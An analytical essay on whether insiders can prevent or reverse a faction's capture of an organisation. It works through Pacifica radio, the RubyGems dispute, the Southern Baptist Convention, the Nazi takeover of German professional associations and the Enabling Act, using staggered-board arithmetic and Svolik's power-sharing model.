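# Whether insiders can stop a faction from taking over their own organisation

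## What the question is and what counts as a takeover

Groups inside companies, political parties, unions, research institutes and government agencies sometimes take control of the whole organisation. They often have help from professionals and technical staff, who may share the group's aims or just want the old leadership gone. Some of these helpers later find that the group means to rule without them. Sociologists and political historians have long asked whether the helpers can still stop the takeover, and how. Since the OpenAI board crisis of 2023, this has also been a practical question for AI companies.

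In an invented case, a public institute for flood forecasting has two hundred staff, who elect a council of nine. The council appoints the director and the heads of department. The engineers think the director wastes money and hides the accounts, so they campaign for a reforming group, which wins five of the nine seats. In its first year, the group opens the accounts and closes two projects. In the second year, it starts appointing only its own people to run departments. In the third year, the council votes to fill its own vacancies from then on, so the engineers who put the group in office can no longer vote it out.

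An *insider* is someone whose job, skill or office gives them a part in running an institution they do not lead. The engineers are insiders, and so is a council member from the minority. A *faction* is an organised group inside an institution whose members act together to direct it. The word implies no judgement of the group's aims. Militant, the Trotskyist group inside Britain's Labour Party, was a faction, and so were the people who organised to expel it. *Capture* happens when a faction gains control of appointments, dismissals and rules, so that others in the institution can no longer remove it by the normal procedure. A *check* is anything insiders do that prevents, reverses, delays or limits a capture.

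Some factions want less than control of the organisation. In a 1978 article on social movements inside organisations, the sociologists Mayer Zald and Michael Berger distinguished coups d'état, bureaucratic insurgencies and mass movements by their breadth, place in the hierarchy, goals and tactics. Middle managers who rebel over one policy may not care who appoints the director.

### Capture and what resembles it

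Most of what the reforming group did at the institute was not capture. Closing two projects was a change of policy, perhaps a bad one, and a later council could reopen them. The group won its five seats in an election. Its appointments are harder to judge. New leaders nearly always bring in people they trust, and the staff can remove the group and its appointees together as long as they elect the council. Appointments become part of a capture when the appointees are the people who would have to remove the group, or who count the votes. At the institute, the rule on vacancies completed the capture.

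In regulatory capture, an outside industry gets the agency that should be regulating it to serve the industry's interests, whereas the capture discussed here is by a faction inside the organisation. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive*, a paper on Georgetown's law school site, traces the theory of regulatory capture to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss later offered a stricter definition, which The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reproduces: regulation turns, consistently or repeatedly, from the public interest towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". As an example of the accusation, Carpenter and Moss quote a columnist who wrote after the Gulf oil spill of 2010 that the MMS, the federal agency responsible for offshore drilling, had been a rubber stamp for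 BP. Even if he was right, the agency could be captured in this way without any change to the rules on who appoints or dismisses its head.

That definition also rests on a judgement about the public interest. In the online magazine ProMarket, Carpenter calls the public interest hard to define and suggests looking to the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. Capture from inside requires no such judgement, because a faction that took over the flood institute would have captured it even if it then forecast floods better than anyone before it.

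### A neutral test, and two cases

The main test of a takeover is whether the group has changed who can remove it. One can check this by comparing the rules and the officeholders before and after, without considering the group's aims. A group can make this change by rewriting the rule for removal or by replacing the people who apply it. Leaders who give more people the power to dismiss them have also changed who can remove them, but that is not a takeover.

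Pacifica, a left-wing American radio network with five stations, clearly meets the test for a takeover, whatever one thinks of its directors' plans for the network. Local station boards had traditionally elected the directors, according to Democracy Now! (2001), a programme that was a party to the dispute. In 1999 the national board made itself self-selecting, as Janssen (2001) reported in the trade newspaper *Current*. A critic of the board wrote in the Los Angeles Times (*Pacifica Should Tune In to Its Listeners*) that the local boards had not consented to losing their voting rights. The change took away outsiders' ability to replace the national board's members over time and left that power with the members alone.

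Their opponents sued, and on 12 December 2001 the foundation settled four lawsuits on terms that required the board to resign. The advisory board at each station would appoint one member to an interim board, which would rewrite the bylaws and make way for a permanent board in 15 months. The struggle had lasted two and a half years, and Democracy Now! counted dozens of broadcasters whom Pacifica had banned or fired. Under the test, the settlement was not a takeover, because the activists gained their seats by restoring other people's right to choose directors. The losers could still call it one, since Janssen judged that it would probably give progressive activists control of the network.

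Pacifica changed its rules again in 2025, and the change shows why it matters who gains power. The Pacifica Foundation describes a settlement under which listeners and staff elect the national board directly, while the local station boards move from managerial duties towards fundraising and community work. The foundation had sued in 2021 to stop an earlier version of these bylaws, which the reformers' side says in the Columbus Free Press that 55 percent of members had endorsed. The change was not a capture, because the power to choose the board went to a wide electorate and not to the board itself, though members of the local boards may well feel that they have lost something.

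The dispute over RubyGems is much less clear. Ruby programmers use RubyGems to install shared code, and the nonprofit Ruby Central runs the accompanying online service. A group of contributors who call themselves the maintainers held administrative rights over the project's account on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. On 9 September 2025 one maintainer renamed the account after Ruby Central and gave control to Marty Haught, the nonprofit's director of open source. In a document reported on by the software news site LWN, Ellen Dash, another maintainer, wrote that the maintainer who renamed the account also removed everyone else "with no warning or communication". The developer Joel Drapper, whose account follows the maintainers' side, says that maintainer downgraded several people's permissions. According to Drapper, Haught called the changes a mistake on 15 September and the maintainer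 undid some of them, but Haught remained an owner. The access changes continued until 18 September, and six contributors quit.

The *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (2026) gives Ruby Central's reasons. Ruby Central wanted to end access to the live service for people who were leaving the organisation, but that access was tied to GitHub rights that it lacked the administrative controls to withdraw. The report concedes that the process was drawn out and poorly communicated. According to the security company Socket, Ruby Central said in October 2025 that it had been following an internal timetable for reviewing access after departures, and that no sponsor had imposed a funding deadline.

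Each side could point to a real fact about removal and call the other the faction. The power to remove people from the GitHub account changed hands, and the maintainers saw that as a takeover. Ruby Central's view was that a few individuals had been holding the controls of a public service and the body responsible for it could not take them back, which also fits the description of people whom nobody can remove. The two sides disagreed about the other half of the definition, the "normal procedure", and whether authority came from the people who maintained the code or from the nonprofit that ran the service. Outsiders could not check even the factual part for themselves because, as LWN explains, GitHub shows roles only to members who have permission to change the code. At Pacifica, by contrast, anyone could compare the bylaws with the earlier version. Where written rules are thin or contested,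 the test can establish what changed, but not whether anyone was entitled to change it.

### Grading the outcome

Every case from here on gets one of five grades.

| Grade | Meaning | At the flood institute |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | The faction never gains control of appointments, dismissals and rules | The staff block the rule on vacancies |
| Reversed | The faction gains control and then loses it | A court or a new vote restores staff elections |
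| Delayed | The faction gains control, but later than it would have | The rule passes two years late |
| One domain protected | The faction controls the institution except for one part of it | The council runs everything but the published forecasts |
| Failed | The faction gains control and keeps it, and no check makes a difference | The council fills its own seats for good |

The Pacifica takeover of 1999 to 2001 counts as reversed. RubyGems gets two grades, depending on who the faction was. If it was Ruby Central, the maintainers failed to stop it. If it was the maintainers, Ruby Central reversed their takeover, though it later transferred the repositories to the Ruby core team. The former maintainers told Socket that Ruby Central did this without telling the people it had removed.

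The grade records what happened to control of the organisation, not how much insiders contributed to that outcome. At Pacifica, the lawsuits clearly mattered, but it is harder to say how much the protests by staff and listeners added. "Delayed" is the hardest grade to award because it requires guessing when the faction would otherwise have won.

### Michels: removal that exists only on paper

The German-born sociologist Robert Michels would probably have found the test too trusting. In *Political Parties* (1911) he argued that the members of any large organisation lose their hold over its leaders even if nobody changes the rules, which he summarised as "Who says organization, says oligarchy". In *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from the book, he starts with size. Ten thousand people cannot meet and debate, so they choose delegates. The delegates' work becomes complicated and starts to require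 training, which the German Social Democrats provided from 1906 at a party school in Berlin. Ordinary members then rely on summary reports because they can no longer follow the work closely enough to judge it. By then they have nobody who could replace the leaders at short notice, so their formal right to dismiss them is of little use. Michels reports that when a member named Vahlteich proposed changing the rules of the General Association of German Workers in 1864, its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, threatened to resign, and the association expelled Vahlteich.

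Michels knew his main example well, having been an active Social Democrat from 1902 to 1907. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts this, and also that large parties at least tend to fall under the control of their professional functionaries. That is a weaker claim than the law he claimed to have found. He drew his evidence mostly from the socialist parties and unions of his day, and in 1966 Zald and Roberta Ash argued that oligarchy is only one of several ways movement organisations can develop.

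Michels's argument also leaves insiders two openings. First, he wrote that leaders beat the members "if only they remain united", and that when a leader does fall, it is usually because a rival group of leaders is rising. Second, he thought leaders had power because nobody else could do their work. In a technical institution, that may be truer of the engineers than of the council.

### Hirschman: leaving or objecting

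The standard scheme for what a dissatisfied insider can do comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). *Exit* is leaving the organisation. *Voice* is objecting from within it. *Loyalty* is the attachment that makes people slow to leave and so gives voice a chance to work. Hirschman at first assumed that exit required no sacrifice unless loyalty held people back, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money. He corrected both assumptions in a follow-up essay with the same title (Hirschman 1980). The protests after the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings reminded him that people sometimes want to take part for its own sake, especially where they see a public interest at stake, and that the effort of voice then becomes a benefit. Exit can also involve a loss even where there is no loyalty. A firm that has spent time and money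 teaching a specialised supplier loses that investment when it switches, and an engineer who has spent ten years on one flood model faces a similar loss on leaving.

Hirschman also argued in the essay that people who stay silent and seem apathetic often care strongly about the outcome but hope somebody else will make the effort.

His scheme fits a capture imperfectly. He was asking how firms and other organisations recover from decline, where exit and voice help by alerting managers who want to do better. A faction that wants sole control may be glad to see its critics leave. Once it has changed the rules, members can still leave but have lost the vote, their formal channel for voice.

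### What early support gives, and what it costs

Unlike the reforming group's lifelong opponents, the engineers who campaigned for it know its leaders and can get a meeting with them. The leaders also cannot easily dismiss these engineers' objections as an old grudge.

The same access can also keep people from leaving. Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, described this from his years as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House between 1961 and 1966. Officials who doubted the war stayed in the discussions, and their colleagues listened to them. George Ball, an undersecretary of state, became the in-house devil's advocate, and the others asked him from time to time to make his case. Thomson supposed that this let Ball feel he had fought for what was right, and let the others feel they had given him a full hearing. The escalation continued. Thomson called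 this the "domestication of dissenters". He also described the "effectiveness" trap, in which an official gives way on today's issue to keep his influence for a later one. Some doubters came to defend the policy. One of Thomson's colleagues spent three quarters of his working days on public relations for the war, and Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, after failing to get a question mark added to the title.

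This is one participant's account, and it does not describe a capture, because voters had elected the president and could remove him. Thomson also allowed that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left sooner. Still, the reasoning about influence seems to apply to a capture too, and there it is more dangerous. An official who holds back on a policy can usually argue again next month. But if an engineer at the institute lets the second year's appointments pass to save her standing for something bigger, the council may have abolished the elections by the third year.

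## How a faction takes control from inside

The council at the flood institute followed a sequence that also occurs in real takeovers. Organisers recruit allies around a grievance that many people already share. They win one office whose holder appoints others, and use it to fill the boards. The boards then change the rules and dismiss staff who object, and the remaining staff comply. The Southern Baptist Convention, America's largest Protestant denomination, went through this sequence over roughly twenty years from 1979. The German lawyers' association went through it within a single year, 1933, though the dismissals came near the start. The two cases are comparable only in procedure. People lost jobs and friendships in the Baptist struggle, whereas German professionals took part in a persecution that ended in genocide.

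### One grievance, one office

Churches in the Southern Baptist Convention govern themselves, without bishops, and send voting delegates, called messengers, to an annual meeting. Boards of trustees run the Convention's six seminaries, its mission agencies and its publishing house. From the 1960s, conservatives complained that some seminary professors were teaching students to doubt the Bible.

Paul Pressler, a Houston judge, and Paige Patterson, who ran a Bible college in Dallas, organised the campaign to change this. Patterson, in *Southern Baptist Theology*, recalls that they began by asking why earlier attempts had failed. Conservatives had won votes before. In 1970 the messengers voted 5,394 to 2,170 to demand the recall and revision of a commentary on Genesis that the convention's own press had published, but the trustees of the press kept their seats. Mohler, who later became president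 of one of the seminaries, writes in *The Southern Baptist Reformation* that the denomination's machinery largely deflected such resolutions.

William Powell, an employee of the convention, had worked out in the early 1970s that the presidency was a better target. The messengers elected a president each year, and he alone chose the Committee on Committees. That committee nominated a second committee, which nominated the trustees, who hired the heads of the seminaries and agencies. The messengers voted on the second committee and on the trustees, but not on the president's choices. A group that won the presidency ten years running could expect to get its trustees onto every board.

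Patterson says he and Pressler also thought they had to know the bylaws and persuade churches to send every messenger the rules allowed, up to ten each. Often only the pastor and his wife had gone before. Candidates for president were to keep their distance from the organisers so that the denominational press could not link them to planning meetings. Patterson admits that this fooled no one, but he thinks it spared the candidates some of the abuse.

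The organisers had to choose their grievance as carefully as they handled the bylaws. According to Mohler, Patterson counted few "movement" conservatives, people ready to fight for control. He called most Southern Baptists "intuitive" conservatives, who believed the Bible and also trusted the convention. The organisers had views on abortion, marriage and much else, but they centred their campaign on inerrancy, the doctrine that the Bible contains no errors. They reasoned that nearly any Baptist would agree with it and that opponents would struggle to explain their objections. A messenger could vote for an inerrantist president for that reason alone, without deciding who should lose a job at a seminary.

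A group of pastors and laymen met at a hotel near Atlanta's airport in 1978 and chose Adrian Rogers, a Memphis pastor, as their candidate for president of the Southern Baptist Convention. He won on the first ballot in June 1979. Their opponents, who became known as the moderates, came close to winning several times after that. In 1984 the group's candidate, Charles Stanley, won with 52 percent of the vote against two challengers, according to Christianity Today's *A Southern Baptist Battle Rages On* (1984). At the same meeting Russell Dilday, president of the largest seminary in Texas, preached against factional politics. The audience interrupted him with applause six times and gave him a standing ovation at the end.

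Stanley won again in 1985 with 55 percent of the vote (Christianity Today, *Church Politics Lead to a Showdown at the Southern Baptist Convention*). Rogers returned in 1986 and won with 54.2 percent against the moderates' candidate, Winfred Moore (Christianity Today, *Conservatives Tighten Their Hold on the Southern Baptist Convention*). Before the 1988 vote, a Houston pastor, John Bisagno, pleaded for a compromise candidate, but the plea failed because many suspected he meant himself (Christianity Today, *Conservatives Rule Southern Baptists*, 1988). The Roanoke Times reported that Jerry Vines won that year by half a percentage point and that Morris Chapman won in 1990 with 58 percent of 38,000 votes, the conservatives' twelfth win in a row. By then the moderates had started sending as many like-minded messengers as they could, which Christianity Today described as copying the conservatives'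 simple strategy.

### How long a staggered board holds out

The organisers needed so many wins because the boards were *staggered*, meaning that the trustees' terms ended in different years and only some seats came open at a time. Suppose that terms last *T* years and 1/*T* of them end each year. A faction that fills every vacancy holds *n*/*T* of the seats after *n* years, so it has a majority after the smallest whole number of years greater than *T*/2.

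With four-year terms, the faction holds half the seats after two years and three quarters after three. With five-year terms, it holds two fifths after two years and three fifths after three. It wins a majority on both boards in the third year, but with four-year terms the old members can no longer outvote it after the second.

Reappointment can nearly double the wait. If every member serves two terms, a seat opens only when someone finishes their second, so *T* becomes the combined length of both terms.

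| Rule | Seats that come free each year | Majority after |
|---|---|---|
| One four-year term | 1/4 | 3 years |
| One five-year term | 1/5 | 3 years |
| Two four-year terms, always renewed | 1/8 | 5 years |
| Two five-year terms, always renewed | 1/10 | 6 years |

Whether the old members gain this time depends on who decides renewals. A faction that can refuse every second term gets its majority on the five-year board in three years, the same as if there were no second terms. If it refuses half of them, members reaching the limit free a tenth of the seats each year and refusals free another twentieth, so the faction has 45 percent after three years and 60 percent after four. If the sitting board can renew its own members without limit, a majority outside the board has to wait for members to die or resign.

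Patterson himself forecast that conservatives would control the boards in six years and hold every seat in ten. This matches the last row of the table, and he did assume that a trustee with two terms would serve no more than ten years.

The chain of committees meant that a president's election affected the choice of trustees only two years later. Messengers approved the second committee a year after electing the president, and elected the trustees it nominated a year after that. Rogers's victory in 1979 therefore produced its first trustees in 1981. On the idealised assumption that conservatives filled every vacancy and every sitting trustee served two full terms, the presidents elected from 1979 to 1983 would account for half of the seats. Stanley's election in 1984 would add another tenth, giving conservatives a majority in 1986.

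In practice, the boards changed more slowly. Nearly every board had a conservative majority by early 1989, but Patterson estimates that the whole effort took twenty years. He calls his ten-year estimate laughable because it didn't allow for mistakes and setbacks.

The same delay later protected the conservatives. If the moderates had gained the half a percentage point they lacked in 1988, their first trustees would have arrived in 1990, on boards filled by nine years of conservative nominations. The moderates would then have needed about six wins in a row, as the conservatives had.

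### What the new boards did with the staff

As the conservatives gained majorities, they imposed new rules and dismissed staff, one institution at a time. In 1987 the trustees of Southeastern Seminary voted to hire only teachers who followed the Baptist Faith and Message, the convention's statement of belief, and the seminary's president, Randall Lolley, resigned. In 1990 the convention's executive committee fired the two editors of its news service without giving a reason. The head of the publishing board resigned under pressure in 1991. A conservative former convention president replaced him, and 159 employees retired that November, some of them unwillingly.

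Dilday's trustees fired him in 1994. The theology faculty put out a statement praising his leadership and doctrine, but they had no say in the decision. The convention revised its statement of belief in 2000, and in 2002 the foreign mission agency began requiring its missionaries to sign their agreement to the new text, and many resigned.

Some moderates left the Southern Baptist Convention. Some churches formed the Alliance of Baptists in 1987, and a larger group created the Cooperative Baptist Fellowship in 1990, which eventually drew about 1,900 churches. The convention still had 42,000 churches in 2004 (Ross, 2004, *25 years later, passions still strong on Southern Baptists’ conservative takeover*), and some churches belonged to both bodies. Those that left outright no longer sent messengers, the delegates who vote at the convention's meetings. When Patterson himself ran for president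 in 1998, nobody stood against him.

In Missouri, conservatives had also won control of the separate state convention. Five of the convention's agencies tried another way to escape that control, changing their charters in 2000 and 2001 so that their boards would elect their own trustees. The convention sued, and four of the five ended up back under its control. The agencies used the same method as Pacifica's directors had in 1999, though they used it to escape a faction.

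### The conservatives' case for calling it a correction

The winners call these events the conservative resurgence, and their opponents call them the fundamentalist takeover. The conservatives say the capture happened before 1979 and that they reversed it. Patterson writes that only about 20 of more than 200 seminary professors were conservative, that every denominational executive was either liberal or too frightened to resist, and that every state Baptist newspaper but Indiana's was unsympathetic. In the conservatives' view, ordinary members who believed every word of the Bible were paying for all this. Richard Land, who took part in the 1979 campaign, told The Washington Times (2009) that the organisers had found a way "to turn the convention back to the people". Pressler told Ross that he had given up an easy life because the salvation of many souls depended on the outcome.

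They can also point out that anyone could campaign for president and that the messengers could replace a committee's nominees from the floor. The Kentucky convention's guide *How SBC Executive Committee and Entity Trustees are Elected* (Cabell, 2023) still stresses that messengers vote on both the nominators and the nominees.

After losing in 1989, Daniel Vestal replied for the moderates that they did not want liberalism taught in seminaries either. Christianity Today quotes him asking whether the convention would allow freedom or impose "a forced conformity". If he was right about his voters, a majority could support the Bible without wanting Lolley or Dilday removed. The 38,000 votes of 1990 also amounted to about one for every 400 members of the denomination, so the voters may not have represented "the people". But the moderates faced the same rules and could have filled the same seats.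 In *Patterson's Election Seals Conservative Control* (Christianity Today, 1998), Patterson conceded that the method may not have been the wisest but insisted that the battle was necessary. In later reflections, he regrets what his opponents and their families suffered.

The conservatives have the stronger case if the test is whether a group has changed who can remove it, because the messengers never lost the right to elect a different president every June.

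### The German professions in 1933

German professionals had grievances about jobs and pay. The universities had turned out more graduates than there were posts, the Depression had put tens of thousands of engineers out of work, and the government had cut officials' pay by a third or more. The historian Konrad Jarausch's *The unfree professions* (1990) follows lawyers, teachers and engineers over half a century. His article *The Perils of Professionalism* (2012, first printed in 1986) describes how many professionals came to want fewer competitors and proposed excluding beginners, Jews or women.

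Nazi lawyers, teachers and engineers promised to do so and founded leagues to rival the established associations. The leagues were small. Jarausch (2002), in *The Conundrum of Complicity*, gives the lawyers' league about 1,500 members at the start of 1933 and the teachers' league about 11,000. The main lawyers' association had about 15,000 members and the primary-school teachers' association 150,000. The only established association the Nazis had won through elections was the national student association, which they took over in the summer of 1931 after victories in campus votes.

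They did not need to repeat this in the other professions, because controlling the national government gave them control there too. Two weeks after the Enabling Act allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws without parliament, the civil service law of 7 April 1933 expelled Jews and political opponents from public posts. At first it exempted Jewish officials who had been appointed before 1914 or had fought at the front. The regime extended the expulsions to lawyers in private practice by treating their work as public office, which Jarausch calls a dubious construction.

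The law threatened some professions far more than others. Jews made up 16.25 percent of lawyers (3,030 people) in the census, which counted them by religion, but 0.57 percent of teachers and 0.71 percent of engineers. In his later lecture, Jarausch says that about a third of doctors and lawyers came from Jewish backgrounds. Background is a wider category than religion, but it is unclear whether this explains a figure twice as high. By 1938 the regime had ended the exemptions and barred the remaining Jewish lawyers and doctors, apart from a few who could serve only Jewish clients and patients. The number of lawyers in Germany fell from about 19,200 in 1933 to about 15,000 in 1939.

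Jewish and democratic leaders resigned from the board of the German lawyers' association in March 1933. Roland Freisler, a Nazi jurist, then sent the association an ultimatum, while Hans Frank, who led the party's lawyers, offered assurances. On 18 May the association's delegates voted to join the Nazi lawyers' league as a body, hoping to keep their organisation intact inside it. The new leadership dissolved the association that December and squandered its assets.

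The primary-school teachers gave way quickly too. The high-school teachers' association, with some 30,000 members, refused to merge with people it considered its social inferiors and survived until 1936. The largest engineers' association fought off a takeover in the spring of 1933 and stayed independent until 1937. The members of both associations had first put Nazis or Nazi sympathisers in charge.

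Many professionals actively cooperated. The high-school teachers' association announced that it wanted to serve the new government. The lawyers' and engineers' organisations expelled "undesirable" members on their own initiative. A few scholars, including the physicist Max Planck, protested against the dismissals, but Jarausch describes the majority's reaction as "deafening silence". He attributes this to long-standing antisemitism, fear of the radical students, and self-interest, since each dismissal opened up a practice or a post. Few professionals had joined the party before 1933, but thousands joined out of opportunism once it was in power.

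Professionals got some of what they wanted. Lawyers' incomes rose, and the schools started hiring again. But professionals also lost control of their associations and their training, and young lawyers now had to serve a badly paid four-year apprenticeship. By mid-1934, socialist observers noticed that the mood had soured. The complaints changed nothing, and Jarausch thinks grumbling became a harmless habit that, if anything, steadied the regime.

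### The last vote that could have worked

The Baptist moderates probably had their best remaining chance in June 1984. On the idealised count, conservatives had by then secured only half of the board seats. Stanley would have missed a first-ballot majority if he had lost two or three votes in every hundred, and Baptist News Global reports that observers had expected a closer race. Moderates would still have had to keep winning the presidency, but they would have been defending boards that were evenly divided. After 1986, a single victory could only have started a recovery that took years.

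The grade is *failed* because the conservatives won control of the boards and kept it. Their win was not a capture in the strict sense, though, because opponents could still regain control. Baptist News Global reported that in 2021 a group calling for a second "conservative resurgence" ran its own candidate for president, and the messengers narrowly rejected him.

The German lawyers last used their own procedure on 18 May 1933, to hand over control of their association. Refusing would not have reinstated anyone the April law had removed, and it would have gained some time at most, because the government could have dissolved the association by decree. The lawyers' case is also rated *failed*. The high-school teachers and the engineers are rated *delayed*, because their associations were taken over about three and four years later than the lawyers', respectively. The delay kept the associations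 and their journals going under leaders the regime could accept, but it did not help the Jewish members whom the engineers had already expelled.

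## Why early supporters react late

Early supporters of a faction learn what it wants by watching how it uses power, and by then it has often used that power to take away their means of stopping it. By mid-1934, for example, the German professionals who were complaining about the Nazis knew far more about them than in early 1933 but were far less able to stop them.

In the reforming group's first year at the flood institute, the staff could still have voted it out, but its work looked like honest reform. The second year's appointments were better evidence of a takeover, but they also left fewer heads of department who would have listened to a worried engineer. By the time she was sure, in the third year, there were no elections left in which she could help vote the group out.

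### A worked example

The figures below are invented. "Evidence" is the probability a well-informed insider would assign to the group wanting sole control. "Chance of success" is the probability that a challenge would stop a group that wants sole control.

| Stage | What the group has done | Evidence | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Won office | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| 2 | Given the first posts to its own people | 30% | 60% | 18% |
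| 3 | Filled most boards and dismissed a critic | 60% | 35% | 21% |
| 4 | Rewritten the rules | 85% | 15% | 13% |
| 5 | Driven out its remaining opponents | 95% | 5% | 5% |

The product is the probability that a challenge at that stage targets a real takeover and stops it. This probability is highest at stage three, when there is still a 40 percent chance that the group is harmless. An insider who waits to be 95 percent certain has a 5 percent chance of stopping the takeover.

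Waiting for the next stage raises the product only if the evidence grows by a larger factor than the chance of success shrinks. Between stages two and three, the evidence doubles while the chance of success falls by less than half, so the product rises. After stage three, the evidence can grow by at most two thirds, from 60 to 100 percent, while the chance of success can fall to zero. The peak would come later in an institution where insiders kept their power for longer. If the chance of success at stage four were 50 percent, for example, the product would peak there at 42.5 percent.

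An early supporter probably reaches each level of evidence later than a lifelong opponent does, because she shares the group's aims and can think of an innocent reason for most of what it does.

### Svolik's model of power-sharing

The political scientist Milan Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) presents a formal model of a similar problem between a dictator and his allies. Svolik developed the argument in a book, *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012).

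A dictator rarely has enough resources to rule alone, so he depends on a *ruling coalition*, the allies who support him and who, together with him, hold enough power to keep the regime in place. But he can use his position to take power from them. No independent authority can enforce an agreement to share power, so the allies' only effective deterrent is the threat to remove him.

The allies have to decide whether to carry out their threat to rebel without seeing clearly what the dictator is doing. In *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) attribute the dictator's opportunity to take more power to this imperfect information, combined with promises that nobody can enforce. The allies are also unsure whether a rebellion would succeed. In the book, Svolik argues that even a little doubt about this makes the threat less credible, so the dictator can sometimes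 take more power unpunished. After he has done this several times, he may be too strong for the allies to stop.

A simpler calculation than Svolik's gives the idea. Suppose the dictator takes a step that costs an ally an amount *L* of influence. A rebellion succeeds with probability *p* and cancels the step. If it fails, the ally still loses *L* and pays a further cost *C*, perhaps his job or his life. He gains by rebelling when

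*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

When *p* is 80 percent, the ally is better off tolerating any step that brings him a loss of less than a quarter of *C*. If that step reduces *p* to 60 percent, he will tolerate a loss of up to two thirds of *C*, and at 35 percent, nearly twice *C*. The dictator can therefore take larger steps over time. An ally who foresaw the whole series would count the later losses too and might rebel at once, but at the first step he doesn't know that more will follow.

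Svolik calls a ruler *contested* while his allies can still credibly threaten to remove him, and *established* once they no longer can. *And Then There Was One!* (2012), Svolik's book chapter on this change, uses Stalin as its main example. He began as an obscure associate of better-known revolutionaries and defeated his rivals gradually. Svolik expects few rulers to become established. Those who do tend to lose power in ways unrelated to their allies. A stroke killed Stalin, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein and a popular uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi.

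Secrecy can't explain every late reaction, since insiders usually notice when a colleague loses his post. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which everyone knows how much power everyone else has, and any group with more power than the rest combined can eliminate them. In a group of three members with power of 3, 4 and 5, any two could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker. The weaker one therefore refuses to join in, and all three survive. If a fourth member has power of 10, the three combine against him because their total is 12. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to the Soviet leaders who eliminated Lavrentii Beria, the strongest among them, after Stalin's death.

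These three act in time because they know everyone's strength and think two moves ahead. Supporters who help a faction remove a rival may not have considered who will be stronger than whom once the rival is gone.

### How many rulers insiders removed

Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by nonconstitutional means. The count excludes natural deaths and constitutional changes of leader, such as those by election, a ruling body's vote or hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of the leaders fell. Regime insiders, meaning anyone from the dictator's inner circle, the government or the repressive apparatus, removed 205 of them, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Svolik calls every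 removal by insiders a coup d'état, even if the military took no part.

The count shows that allies can be dangerous to a dictator, but it omits failed rebellions, so it can't be used to estimate the odds that an ally's rebellion will succeed. About half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed. Successful rebels also did not necessarily go back to sharing power. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, for example, ousted Tunisia's president in 1987 and ruled until an uprising drove him out in 2011.

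The comparison with an ordinary organisation is only approximate. Unlike generals, engineers have no troops, but they can usually appeal to the courts, as Pacifica's listeners did.

### Papen's conservatives, 1933 to 1934

Franz von Papen, a conservative aristocrat who had been chancellor for part of 1932, helped persuade President Paul von Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Papen and his allies wanted the support of Hitler's mass following and expected to control him. When a fellow conservative warned him, Papen reportedly replied that within two months they would have pushed Hitler so far into a corner that he would squeak.

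On paper, the conservatives held most of the government. Hitler's cabinet included only two other Nazis, Wilhelm Frick as interior minister and Hermann Göring as minister without portfolio. Papen became vice-chancellor and commissioner for Prussia, where about three fifths of Germans lived. Alfred Hugenberg, leader of the German National People's Party, ran the economics and agriculture ministries. Hindenburg could dismiss the chancellor and had agreed to receive Hitler only in Papen's presence.

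The conservatives did not control the police. Göring took charge of Prussia's interior ministry, nominally under Papen, and in February 1933 he enrolled about 50,000 auxiliary policemen, most of them from the Nazi party's stormtroopers and the SS. Papen had made this easier in July 1932, when, as chancellor, he deposed Prussia's government and put its police under national control. The conservatives could not count on the army either, because the defence minister, General Werner von Blomberg, sympathised with Hitler.

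The conservatives' best chance probably came before the cabinet was sworn in. Hitler wanted new elections, which would probably strengthen his party at its partners' expense, and Hugenberg objected. The others urged Hugenberg not to keep the president waiting, and he gave way.

After that, the conservatives lost their positions quickly. Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties after the Reichstag fire of 27 February. The Enabling Act of 23 March let the cabinet make laws without emergency decrees from the president, so Papen's access to him mattered much less. In April Göring took over Prussia's government. Hugenberg resigned in June, and his party dissolved itself.

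Papen did not attack the regime's methods in a major speech until 17 June 1934, at the University of Marburg. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, stopped the newspapers from printing it. Papen offered to resign, but Hitler persuaded him to wait. In the purge that began on 30 June, the Nazis killed Edgar Jung, who had written the speech, and Herbert von Bose, Papen's press chief. They put Papen under house arrest. President Hindenburg died on 2 August, and Hitler took over his office. Papen went to Vienna as Hitler's envoy.

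This case is graded *failed*. In Svolik's terms, Hitler was arguably still a contested ruler when Papen spoke, because Hindenburg could dismiss him. But by then the conservatives had lost control of Prussia and no longer had a party, and dismissing Hitler would have required an army willing to enforce it.

### Two parliaments that voted away their power

The Enabling Act needed a two-thirds majority because it let the cabinet depart from the constitution. The governing parties had only 340 seats, so they needed votes from deputies whom the act would make powerless.

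In *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008), the sociologist Ivan Ermakoff asked why those deputies agreed. He also studied the vote of 10 July 1940 at Vichy, in which the French National Assembly transferred full powers to Marshal Philippe Pétain. He calls such decisions *collective abdications*, in which a body votes away its power to resist and so makes its own subjection legitimate.

The German deputies passed the act by 444 votes to 94. All 94 votes against it came from Social Democrats, according to Ermakoff's *Abdication and political collapse*, an article in the online encyclopedia Politika. The Communists were in jail or in hiding. The French vote was 569 to 80.

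Even the Catholic Centre Party, with 72 deputies present, could have blocked the bill only if another party had also refused to support it. With 538 deputies voting in Berlin, the bill needed 359 votes. If only the Centre had switched to voting against it, the bill would still have passed with 372. If the 19 deputies of the Bavarian People's Party had joined them, it would have failed with 353. A boycott would not have worked, because the Reichstag had just changed its rules to count unexcused absentees as present.

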